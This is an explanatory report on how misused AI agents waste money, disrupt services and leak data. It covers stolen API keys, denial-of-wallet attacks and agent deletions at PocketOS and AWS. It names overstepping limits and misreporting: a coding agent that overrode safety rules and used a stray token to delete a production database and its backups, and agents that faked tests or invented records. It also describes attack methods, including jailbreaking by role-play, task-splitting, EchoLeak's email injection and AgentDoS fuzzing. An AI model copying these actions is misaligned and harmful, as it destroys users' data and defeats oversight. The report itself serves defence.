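An authorised user who misuses an agent mainly gains access that they don't have themselves, and speed matters less. In the firewall-log example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the patching agent has permission to change files almost anywhere on the organisation's devices. The insider hides the deletion in a routine request to patch every device, asking the agent to clean up the logs "while you are at it".

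The insider had no authority to delete those logs. They record traffic between the company's network and the outside world, so an investigator would want to see them if, say, the insider had been sending company files to a private server. The patch makes the whole request look like maintenance. A real administrator might also say "clean up" when a disk is getting full, so the insider doesn't need an elaborate trick to persuade the agent.

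The agencies list this under behaviour risks, but the permissions look like the bigger mistake. A more cautious model might have requested a reason for deleting the logs, but it might then have deleted them anyway. The guidance also recommends running agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, which would have blocked the deletion however the model handled the request, while still letting the agent apply patches.

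Something similar could happen at the invented company. Suppose each of the 40 support staff can open only the records attached to their own tickets, but the agent can read all 20,000. One of them asks the agent for a former partner's address. Unless the database checks the employee's rights as well as the agent's, the employee will probably get the address without needing any technical skill, and the lookup will be one of many the agent makes that day.

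The firewall example is hypothetical. Employers have little reason to publicise real cases, so public reports are not a reliable measure of how common they are.

### Testing whether a model refuses

Developers train models to refuse harmful work and test them before release. In a typical test, they give the model tools, often simulated, ask it to carry out malicious tasks and count how often it refuses. The tests also need similar-looking legitimate tasks, because a model that refused all security work would get a perfect score but be useless to defenders. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks.

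A high refusal rate is reassuring about someone who asks once and gives up. A determined operator will ask again. Suppose a model refuses 98% of malicious requests and that every attempt is independent of the last. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 64% after 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse each time for the same good reason, which lowers the figure, but an attacker also learns from every refusal and rewords the request. The six agencies recommend that evaluators draw several responses to the same prompt, to bring out the full range of what an agent might do. They also warn that agents may behave differently when a test is under way.

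The espionage group got past Claude's training by role-playing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Companies do hire people to attack their systems, and those people make much the same requests, so a model that has only the operator's word cannot easily tell a real tester from an attacker. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes criminals who repeatedly told Cursor's coding agent the same story. That account is based on Gambit's findings and data that Reuters reviewed.

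The group also divided the work so that each job looked legitimate by itself. An administrator might reasonably ask an agent to check whether a password works, or to list the services on a network. A test that scores one request at a time will miss an attack built from such requests, and may count the model's cooperation as correct. The sustained pattern of its activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic has since improved the classifiers it uses to scan requests for signs of hacking, and is working on detecting autonomous attacks earlier, but refusal scores don't measure how well these defenses work.

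One developer's good score also doesn't protect against an operator who can switch to another developer's model. The September operator used four models from three developers, all through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account, and could try another model if one refused a job.

Refusal tests are worst suited to the firewall request because only some employees may delete old logs. The model can judge whether to comply only if someone has told it who is asking and what they are allowed to do.

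### Tracing an agent to its operator

After an attack, investigators may find evidence in the victim's logs, in the model supplier's records, or on the attacker's servers, but they rarely get all three. The Spanish organisation could describe what the agent had done inside its application, but the published account does not identify the attacker.

Model suppliers can see more. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities. But its report names a state sponsor without giving the evidence. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic also could not see what the group did with other companies' models, only what happened on Claude.

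Gambit had access to the attacker's server but could not identify the attacker. It knows that the operator's OpenRouter account spent $7,005.71 in four weeks and that the operator typed short instructions in Chinese, but it does not attribute the campaign to any group or country. SOCRadar has not attributed the November thefts to a known group either. In both cases, the operator had left a server open to the internet. The public record probably underrepresents more careful attackers, who would not have made that mistake.

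Investigators can disrupt an attack without knowing who is behind it, though perhaps only temporarily. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) reports that Gambit warned the victims and worked with the internet company Cloudflare and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to block the September operator's servers. According to Cloudflare, the operator kept setting up new ones.

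The six agencies propose giving each agent inside an organisation a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. The organisation would keep a registry of approved agents and their roles, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key not listed. When one agent delegates work to another, the system should record the chain of permissions and set an expiry time for them.

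This would show which agent deleted the firewall logs, but the organisation also needs to know which employee asked it to. The record therefore has to connect each action to the request behind it, and the agent must not be able to erase that record. The agencies acknowledge that this gets difficult when agents create further agents or use tools outside the monitoring system. The logs also become very large and repetitive. An organisation that runs a few agents with narrow jobs will find this much easier.

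A company's registry can't identify a criminal's agent, because the criminal won't register it. Organisations could in principle share a registry and turn away any agent without an accountable operator, but this would mainly identify honest operators, because an agent with a stolen password can pass for a person. Identity checks by model suppliers and services such as OpenRouter would probably catch more attackers, but would somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy. They wouldn't catch an attacker who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers. Anthropic also wants companies to share more information about threats. This would help most with campaigns like September's, where each developer could have seen only the part that ran on its own model.

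## How does a misused agent waste working time and money?

After an attacker takes over its agent, the invented support company has to switch the agent off, work without it and find out what it did. This takes up paid staff time even if the attacker only wanted customer records. Other attackers want computing power, which the account owner has to pay for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list productivity losses first among the harms, but don't say how to measure them.

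### The parts of the loss

| Part | How it could arise at the support company |
|---|---|
| Idle staff | People can't answer tickets that normally reach them through the agent |
| The agent's missing output | Tickets pile up that the agent would have sorted |
| Destroyed work | Someone has to rewrite notes and replies that the agent deleted |
| Redone work | The agent filed tickets wrongly, so staff handle them again |
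| Checking | Staff read through what the agent did, including everything it did correctly |
| Paid computing | The model supplier charges the company for the attacker's requests |

These can overlap. If staff leave their own tickets to sort the agent's by hand, the company loses those hours once, and shouldn't count them again as the agent's missing output. A simple estimate is

loss = people affected × hours lost × hourly cost × share of work stopped + wasted computing + rework,

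where rework includes checking, replacing destroyed work and clearing any backlog.

Suppose the agent is off for six hours, each of the 40 staff costs the company $60 an hour, and none of them can work without it. The first part of the formula gives 40 × 6 × $60 = $14,400. If they can do half their work without the agent, the figure drops to $7,200. The company could estimate the share of work lost from its ticket counts. If it normally closes 50 tickets an hour and closes 25 during the outage, half the work has stopped.

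The $14,400 is what the company paid in wages for work it didn't get. It isn't extra spending, because the company would have paid those wages anyway. The company may recover some of the lost work if staff catch up during normal hours the next day.

Hiring outside investigators adds a direct expense. In a case study of stolen AI access, the incident-response firm Blackpanda prices an on-demand investigation at $15,000 for 30 hours. The firm was advertising a much cheaper subscription, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. Still, a few days of specialist help could plausibly cost as much as six hours of idle time for 40 people.

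### Running AI on someone else's account

The operator behind the card thefts of September 2026 spent about $7,000 on AI models in four weeks. A criminal with a stolen API key can charge such costs to someone else, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking.

A program identifies itself to a model supplier with an API key, and the supplier charges by the token, a small piece of text. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that many suppliers don't limit how much an account can use, because a limit might interrupt a customer's work. They bill for the usage later, so a customer whose key is stolen may not notice for some time.

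Thieves find keys in public code, steal them with malware or collect them through poisoned software packages. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a search through data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. The data, which criminals had released free as a sample, contained 24 working keys for AI services. A thief who gets into a developer's account can also create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts.

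Many thieves then resell the access through a service that sends customers' requests through stolen accounts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one such service, which charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs.

A thief can also gain access to a paid model through an agent. In March 2026, a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR was running agents through a web application with a flaw that silently disabled its login. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the site, prompted an agent to reveal its model key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over the next three weeks.

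The smallest victims may suffer most. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relates a developer's account of a stolen API key at a Mexican firm with three developers. The firm normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, but the thief spent $82,314 in 48 hours. That daily rate was almost 7,000 times normal. The developer's own figure, a 455-fold spike, compares two days with a whole month. Google's initial response suggested that the charges would stand, and the developer said they would bankrupt the firm. Unit 42 reports that victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

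Larger organisations have lost more. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports findings from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on incidents that Google's Mandiant business investigated. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thief's access. The security firm Sysdig (2024) had earlier given that daily figure as a potential cost. Sugue adds that several victims had never activated the model services the thieves used. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore still get a large AI bill if its cloud account allows someone to switch the service on.

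Adding these figures together would give a misleading total. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect's unexpected $25,000 bill and another organisation's loss of nearly $1 million. The second sounds much like a case that Unit 42 describes, and may be the same one. The amounts also measure different things. METR's $600,000 is what the credits would have cost, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

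Some attackers run up the bill on purpose, which the security firm CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting". *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) also describes a CrowdStrike case from May 2026 in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down. CrowdStrike did not give the final bill, and the number of requests is a poor measure of it because one request can cost far more than another.

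Stolen computing can waste staff time too. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) notes that a thief may exhaust the victim's quota, the amount of use its supplier allows. The victim's own agent then stops working. A spending cap has the same drawback. Google introduced monthly caps for Gemini developers in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). If the support company set a cap of $2,000 and a thief used it up, the agent would be off until someone raised the cap or replaced the key. A six-hour outage would then bring the loss to at most $16,400 before any rework. That is much better than an unlimited bill, but most of the loss would now be in wages, which makes it harder to see.

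### Making an agent run up its own bill

An attacker can also waste an agent's budget without stealing a key, by making the agent do more work than its task needs. The six agencies call attacks that deliberately consume computing power, memory or paid requests "sponge attacks". Researchers call such an attack "denial of wallet" when its aim is to cost the victim money.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who control the results of a tool the agent already uses. In their example, a user asks for a report and the agent calls a document search. The search returns a long page of padding with a notice that more matches follow on the next page, so the agent requests that page too. Many agents resend the whole history to the model at every step, and the supplier charges for all of it each time.

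If the agent starts with *P* tokens of text, each tool result adds *T* more, and the agent calls the model *N* times, the total input is

*N* × *P* + ½ × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *T*.

Suppose *P* is 2,000 tokens and *T* is 1,000. Ten calls use 65,000 tokens of input, while 100 calls use 5.15 million, about 79 times as much. Input grows the same way in a long, legitimate task, so the attack is hard to recognise from the bill alone.

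In the experiments, the 69 attack sessions with a known price cost $0.82 on average, and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025, but they involved a different task, so the comparison is rough. In a closer comparison, with both kinds of session held to four steps, the attacks added at most 31% to the cost and one type added almost nothing, so attackers raise the cost mainly by keeping the agent running.

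In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server that drew agents into long chains of calls and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The server still returned the normal result at the end, so a user might notice only that the agent was slow.

These attacks look much less useful to a vandal than a stolen key. At $0.82 a session, an attacker would need about 122,000 sessions to waste $100,000. Many of the models Zhang and colleagues tested were older ones such as GPT-4o, and an agent that runs for hours on an expensive model could waste more. The researchers did not estimate how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory.

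A limit on spending per task would stop the worst of this waste. Shortening the agent's history also helps, provided the agent keeps what it needs. When Zhang and colleagues deleted earlier tool results, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. When the team replaced the results with short summaries, agents completed 10 or 11, depending on the model supplier. The team also checked 95 public code repositories of tool servers and related software. Of these, 17 had any relevant safeguard and only one limited cost. The missing limits are less of a concern because they belong mainly in the software that runs the agent.

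An agent can waste money without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed public incidents for the security firm Cyera in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They report that every agent in their cases of financial harm lacked a spending limit, and suggest that limits could reduce a $47,000 loss to $200.

### Deleted work

The best-known cases of destroyed work also had no attacker. Halamish and Tokarev describe a user who left a coding agent unattended for about 40 minutes, and it erased much of a Windows system drive, including installed programs, user profiles and project files. In April 2026, a coding agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS overrode explicit safety instructions during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and then its backups, within seconds.

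Small mistakes can waste working time and money when an agent deletes a user's files. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation that Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac because it had included the user's home folder in a list of things to remove. On the forum for the Cursor coding tool, someone replying to *The cursor completely formatted my C drive* explained that Cursor's deletion protection covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the terminal commands it could also run.

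These cases show what an agent can destroy with the access it has, but not how often people misuse agents. An attacker who took over the same agents could have caused the same losses and left the victims with the same work to replace.

The time and money lost depend heavily on the backups. A company with a good copy from the night before loses the time it takes to restore the copy and redo the day's work. PocketOS's agent also deleted the backups, which can turn hours of rework into weeks. Halamish and Tokarev recommend requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes anything, which seems well worth the few seconds it takes.

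### Work that is quietly wrong

People may take weeks to notice that some entries in a database are false, although they usually notice a missing database within minutes. Halamish and Tokarev found agents that had invented records, faked successful software tests and silently undone people's work. *SoK* lists silent corruption as a typical result of poisoning the documents an agent consults.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work it spoils. Suppose a planted note leads the support agent to mark some unpaid refund requests as resolved. The agent handles 400 tickets a day, and checking one takes two minutes. If the company finds out after a day, checking them all takes about 13 hours and costs $800. After 30 days, checking all 12,000 tickets costs $24,000. This is more than the six-hour outage cost, and it doesn't include paying the refunds or calming the customers.

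Most of those 12,000 tickets are probably fine, but staff don't know which ones. They could find out from a good log. If it showed that the agent had read the planted note while handling only 600 tickets, checking those would cost $1,200.

Backups are less useful here than after a deletion, because the last month's backups contain the false entries. Restoring an older one would also erase a month of good work. Other people and programs have already acted on the errors, so a mistake in one ticket could end up in a refund forecast or a letter to the customer.

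Silent corruption isn't always worse. A wrong label on an old ticket may never matter, and a deletion without backups can finish a company.

### Why companies rarely record the loss

The published figures mostly cover computing, because suppliers invoice for it. When a misused agent leaves 40 people waiting, their wages appear in the accounts as usual, so a manager who wanted to know the cost would have to ask how long each person was stuck and what they did instead.

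METR was unusually open about its incident, but it gave a cost only for the credits. It also investigated the theft, replaced credentials, wiped a laptop, set up a new review process and had a consultant check its findings, but it didn't say how much time this work took. Sysdig likewise mentions the people and technology needed to stop such attacks as a separate cost.

Sometimes nobody notices the loss. METR's evaluations routinely use large amounts of computing and produce many spurious errors, so heavy use didn't stand out. Its dashboard didn't show all users the requests the supplier had rejected, and because the credits were free, there was no bill to question. Shivam notes that companies often leave AI usage to their IT or finance staff, although an odd pattern of requests may be the only sign of a theft.

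Halamish and Tokarev found more than twice as many deletions as hidden failures, but they acknowledge that public reports skew towards dramatic incidents and almost certainly undercount those that leave no trace. The ratio therefore can't show which kind wastes more time.

### Setting the loss against the time saved

A company might object that the $14,400 figure leaves out the time the agent saves. If the agent saves each of the 40 staff an hour a day, it makes up the 240 hours lost in the outage in six working days. The company could then argue that a one-day outage matters little if the agent works well for the rest of the year.

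Anyone deciding whether to use the agent at all should count its savings as well as its losses, and examine both equally closely. The savings should be reduced by the time staff spend checking the agent's work on ordinary days. An incident's losses still matter even if the savings are larger, because the company could have kept most of those savings with a spending limit, better logs and narrower access. A review after an incident should therefore compare what those precautions would have cost with the losses they would have prevented. It should also consider that customers bear some of the delays, though the savings go to the company.

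Cutting staff because an agent works well can also make an outage worse. If the company had cut its support team from 60 people to 40, it would save more on every normal day but have 20 fewer people to answer tickets by hand when the agent was off.

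## How does a misused agent interrupt a service?

Customers notice when nobody answers their tickets, though they don't see the company's wasted wages or AI bill. The invented support company could lose its service in four ways. An attacker could overload the agent until it stops responding, or make it delete or change something the service depends on, such as the ticket database. One agent's failure could spread to others that rely on it. The company could also discover that someone has taken over the agent and switch it off, leaving nothing to do its work.

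### Overloading an agent

An agent runs on a server with limited memory and disk space, and if either runs out, the agent may stop working for everyone who uses it. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for ways to cause this through ordinary-looking requests, such as asking an agent to download a file. They assumed the attacker is a member of the public who can only send the agent messages.

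The method of attack depends on how long the agent keeps the data it collects. If it discards everything after each request, the attacker has to exhaust the server with a single request, perhaps by having the agent load the same huge web page a thousand times. If it keeps data until the chat session ends, the attacker can build up the load over many messages. Some agents never delete certain files. One popular agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 MB, and limited the number of messages in a session. But the files stayed on the disk after the session ended, so someone who kept opening new sessions could fill a 10 GB disk with 34 downloads.

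Luo and colleagues built a tool called AgentDoS to find such flaws. It first searches an agent's source code for places where the agent stores data, works out how long the data stays there, and rules out places that users can't influence or that have a firm size limit. Across 20 popular open-source agents, this left 2,025 places to test.

A language model then writes a plain-English request meant to reach each place. AgentDoS sends the request, measures how close the agent came to the target code and how much memory or disk space it used, and has the model rewrite the most promising requests. This is a form of fuzzing, in which testers send a program many varied inputs until one breaks it. AgentDoS spends at most 20 minutes on each place and reports a flaw if the agent stops responding.

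It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of the flaws, all in three projects (AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI), have received CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue. The search took about six hours and $44 in model fees per agent. That is cheap for a developer, and would be for an attacker who built a similar tool, because the agents' code is public.

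Luo and colleagues report that every flaw AgentDoS flagged was real (100% precision) and that it found 36 of 38 known flaws (94.7% recall). However, they had no independent list of flaws to test against. The 38 were the 36 that AgentDoS found, which included all three found by an older tool, plus two that the team discovered by hand.

Those two came from a random sample of 103 places that AgentDoS had not flagged, about 5% of the total. If the other places contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39 flaws and its true recall is closer to 48%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but developers shouldn't assume an agent is safe because it passes the test.

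The agents also ran on the minimum hardware they needed, which was 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space by default. A larger server would take longer to fill, but it would still fill eventually if nobody deleted the files.

It can be hard to tell who caused the failure. An attacker can fill the disk almost to its limit and leave. The next customer's ordinary request then crashes the agent, and that customer appears responsible.

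AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. Such limits can interfere with legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs hundreds of papers. The support agent mostly reads short messages, so the company could set low limits without much inconvenience.

An attack can also make a service unusable without crashing it. *OTora* describes attacks that made agents generate up to ten times as much reasoning text and slowed them about tenfold, while their accuracy stayed near normal. A company that tracked only its agent's accuracy would not notice the problem, even as customers gave up waiting.

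### When agents overload each other

An overload can also begin without an attacker. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a planning agent divides up a job, a retrieval agent looks up information, and an execution agent carries out the steps. The agents pass vague subtasks back and forth, and a coordination flaw makes them keep replanning. Each handoff adds messages and tool calls until the system runs short of resources.

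A simple model shows how a small flaw could do this. Suppose each handoff leads to *r* more handoffs on average. If *r* is below 1, one initial handoff produces an expected total of

1 / (1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *r* = 0.95 it is 20. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. A developer might raise *r* by telling each agent to ask again whenever an answer is unclear, which sounds sensible for any single agent.

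In the agencies' scenario, parts of the system then fail, some agents invent results, and others accept these as true. One agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. These instructions compromise a neighbouring agent and expose sensitive documents, so the incident now affects integrity and confidentiality as well as availability. The later stages require an agent to have access to a bad tool, so a list of approved tools could stop the sequence there even if the overload continued.

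The agencies recommend isolating agents from one another and using rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a more specific control that gives each step of a task a one-time budget tied to verified progress, so agents that kept replanning the same job would run out of budget. But progress can be hard to verify. Software can check whether a support ticket has been answered more easily than whether another hour of research was useful.

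This scenario is hypothetical, and the studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed offer little evidence on failures of this kind.

### Deleting something the service needs

Two outages that involved no attacker show what someone who took over the same agents could do.

The first is the deletion of PocketOS's database, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026. Car-rental firms use the company's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. The agent searched for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's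 hosting provider.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't realised that it could delete live data. The deleted volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had records of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

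Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April, three days after the deletion, saying that Railway had recovered everything.

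Crane says that every Railway token had full powers, while Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, the token could do far more than manage domains. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

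The other outage happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of the report. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

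In its statement, Amazon doesn't dispute the 13 hours or deny that Kiro changed the environment. The two explanations can both be true, because Kiro may have chosen a drastic action that a badly configured role allowed. Amazon argues that any developer tool or person with that role could have caused the same problem. If so, an attacker who had taken over Kiro could have caused it too, and might have picked a more important service.

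The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon denied this, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates another Amazon statement to 11 March. In it, Amazon discussed several outages on its shopping site, including one involving an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again said that AI was not the cause, but the episode suggests another way to attack a service. Someone who could edit such a wiki might cause an outage through an agent with no access to production systems, if an engineer trusted the agent's advice.

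Halamish and Tokarev found 30 incidents in which an AI system disrupted a digital or physical service with no attacker involved. They counted deletions separately, although deleting a database can also stop a service, so 30 may be too low even for the incidents they reviewed.

### Switching off a compromised agent

The support company would be right to switch its agent off after a takeover, even though this causes an outage. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the company could therefore cause an outage by taking over the agent in an obvious way, or perhaps just by convincing the company that a takeover has happened.

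The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "graceful degradation", or keeping some functions running when others fail. The support company could remove the agent's access to email and customer records but let it keep sorting tickets. To do this safely, the company would need to know how the attacker got in. If the attacker had planted a false note in the agent's memory, the agent might still sort tickets wrongly. Turning everything off first and restoring functions one at a time would be safer.

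The agencies also recommend failover, in which a standby system takes over from one that failed. This works well when a server breaks, but a standby copy of the same agent would read the same poisoned ticket and might well follow the same instructions. The company needs a different kind of backup, such as a simple program that puts tickets in order of arrival, or staff who have practised sorting them by hand.

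It should also keep an earlier version of the agent's instructions, tools and memory, so that it can return to a version it trusts.

### Measuring a disruption

Five measures cover most of what a company needs to know about an outage.

| Measure | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No exact figure; customers were working again, with gaps, by the time Crane wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion | About 13 hours, according to the Financial Times's sources |
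| Users affected | Car-rental firms and people collecting cars; no count published | Users of one tool in one region; no count published |
| Share of function lost | Probably the whole service at first, then three months of records | One tool out of hundreds of AWS services |
| Time to restore everything | About three days | No separate figure published |
| Data lost since the last backup | Three months' worth, until Railway recovered it | None reported |

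Duration and time to restore can differ a lot. PocketOS's customers could use the software again well before their missing bookings came back. A company that reported only duration would leave out the days its customers spent reconstructing their records.

Duration alone is also a poor measure of how serious an outage was. Someone who can't check their cloud spending can usually look the next day, which may be why nobody contacted Amazon, but a rental firm with customers queuing on a Saturday morning can't wait. Multiplying the hours by the number of users and the share of function they lost gives a better idea of the scale, but this still treats all hours as equally important.

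At the support company, suppose the agent is off for six hours and customers can't get any help for the first three. An outside call centre then takes over, while the company's own staff continue to wait. Suppose also that each hour without support costs the company $5,000 in refunds, cancelled orders and compensation. The disruption costs

3 hours × $5,000 = $15,000.

This doesn't include the $14,400 in wages for idle staff, so the company can add the two without double counting. The call centre's fee would be extra. If half the customers could still get help during those three hours, the $15,000 would fall to about $7,500.

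The hourly figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Customers may barely notice a ten-minute delay, but a company could lose a major contract in the third hour of an outage. It could make a better estimate from past outages if it kept records of refunds and cancellations.

### Why reversibility matters more than accuracy

PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model at the time, with explicit rules against destructive actions. Three months later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. These cases show that choosing a good model isn't enough to protect a database. Two cases are too few to estimate how often either model makes such mistakes, and newer models may well make fewer.

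The average downtime from mistakes is roughly

number of mistakes × time to recover from each.

Suppose the support agent, which handles 400 tickets a day, deletes something important once every 20,000 tickets, or once every 50 days. If recovery takes 72 hours, the company loses 72 hours of service every 50 days. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would reduce this to an average of 7.2 hours. If the company kept the old model but could undo a deletion in ten minutes, it would lose ten minutes of service every 50 days.

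The case for reversibility is stronger when there is an attacker. A model's accuracy on ordinary tickets is a poor guide to how it will respond to planted instructions. If an attack succeeds, a more capable model may carry out the deletion more competently. An undo function works equally well whether the agent made a mistake or someone tricked it.

Backups protect data from an agent only if the agent can't reach them. They should be stored in a different place from the original, under an account whose credentials the agent doesn't have. Railway's copies were off-site and, as far as the published accounts show, the agent's token couldn't delete them. Without a usable copy, the loss may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving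 the programme unable to air.

The company also has to decide how often to make backups. With nightly backups, a deletion just before the next one would destroy the records of up to 400 tickets. Hourly backups would reduce that to about 17, if tickets arrived evenly through the day and night. Staff should also practise restoring the backups, because an untested one may be incomplete or take days to load.

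Some actions are difficult or impossible to undo. The company can't recall an email full of customer records, and it may struggle to recover a refund. Accuracy and human approval still matter for these actions. Accuracy also matters for preventing small errors that nobody would notice in time to reverse.

A delay before permanent deletion also helps only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. If the support company had a 48-hour delay and nobody working for the 63 hours between five o'clock on Friday afternoon and eight on Monday morning, a deletion on Friday evening could become permanent before anyone returned.

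## How does a misused agent expose private data?

Agents are useful to data thieves because much of an agent's ordinary work is looking up information in private files and passing it on. A company can't take back a customer record that a stranger has copied, though it can restore a deleted one from a backup.

### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can use planted instructions to steal data if an agent has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can influence, and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that combining the three makes theft easy. The invented support company's agent meets all three conditions because it can open all 20,000 customer records, reads tickets from anyone who writes in, and can send email. If the company removes any one of these, an attacker can no longer use a ticket to steal the records.

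| Condition removed | How the company could do it | What the attacker could still get |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The database releases only the record of the customer who sent the ticket | Their own record |
| Untrusted content | Customers pick a request from a fixed menu and can't write freely | Nothing, because the agent never reads their text |
| A way to send data out | The agent writes drafts, and a person checks and sends them | Nothing, unless the person misses other people's records in a draft |

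Limiting access suits this company best because each ticket concerns one customer. It would work much less well for an assistant meant to search a manager's whole mailbox. Untrusted content is also hard to keep out. For example, Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, said he might compromise an agent that reads a calendar just by sending an invitation, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

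Developers therefore tend to focus on stopping data from leaving. Willison found that they had promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took. But there are many other routes. For example, stolen text can be hidden in the web address of an image the agent loads or a link the user clicks. Letting the support agent email only addresses already on file would not be enough either, because the attacker may be a customer whose address is on file.

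Ratashak, in *The Principal-Agents Problems 1*, recommends Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent to meet at most two of the three conditions. He applies it to an imaginary airline chatbot that knows every passenger's passport number. A company that wants an agent to meet all three can buy a filter for planted instructions. Willison is deeply suspicious of filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, which he considers "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets past the filter.

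The three conditions apply only to theft. An agent that cannot send anything out can still delete the records or fill them with false information.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak what it had read. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

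The email looked like ordinary business correspondence and mentioned a subject the employee was likely to ask about, such as leave policy. When the employee asked about it, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents and followed the instructions in the email. Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained private details. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent those details to the attacker.

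SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a relevant question, so an attacker might have had to wait. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defences the attack got past: a filter for planted instructions, the removal of outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which images could load. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so an email to a finance director would have put far more data at risk than one to a new recruit.

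Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. The details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, which makes Copilot safer but may cause it to miss relevant information.

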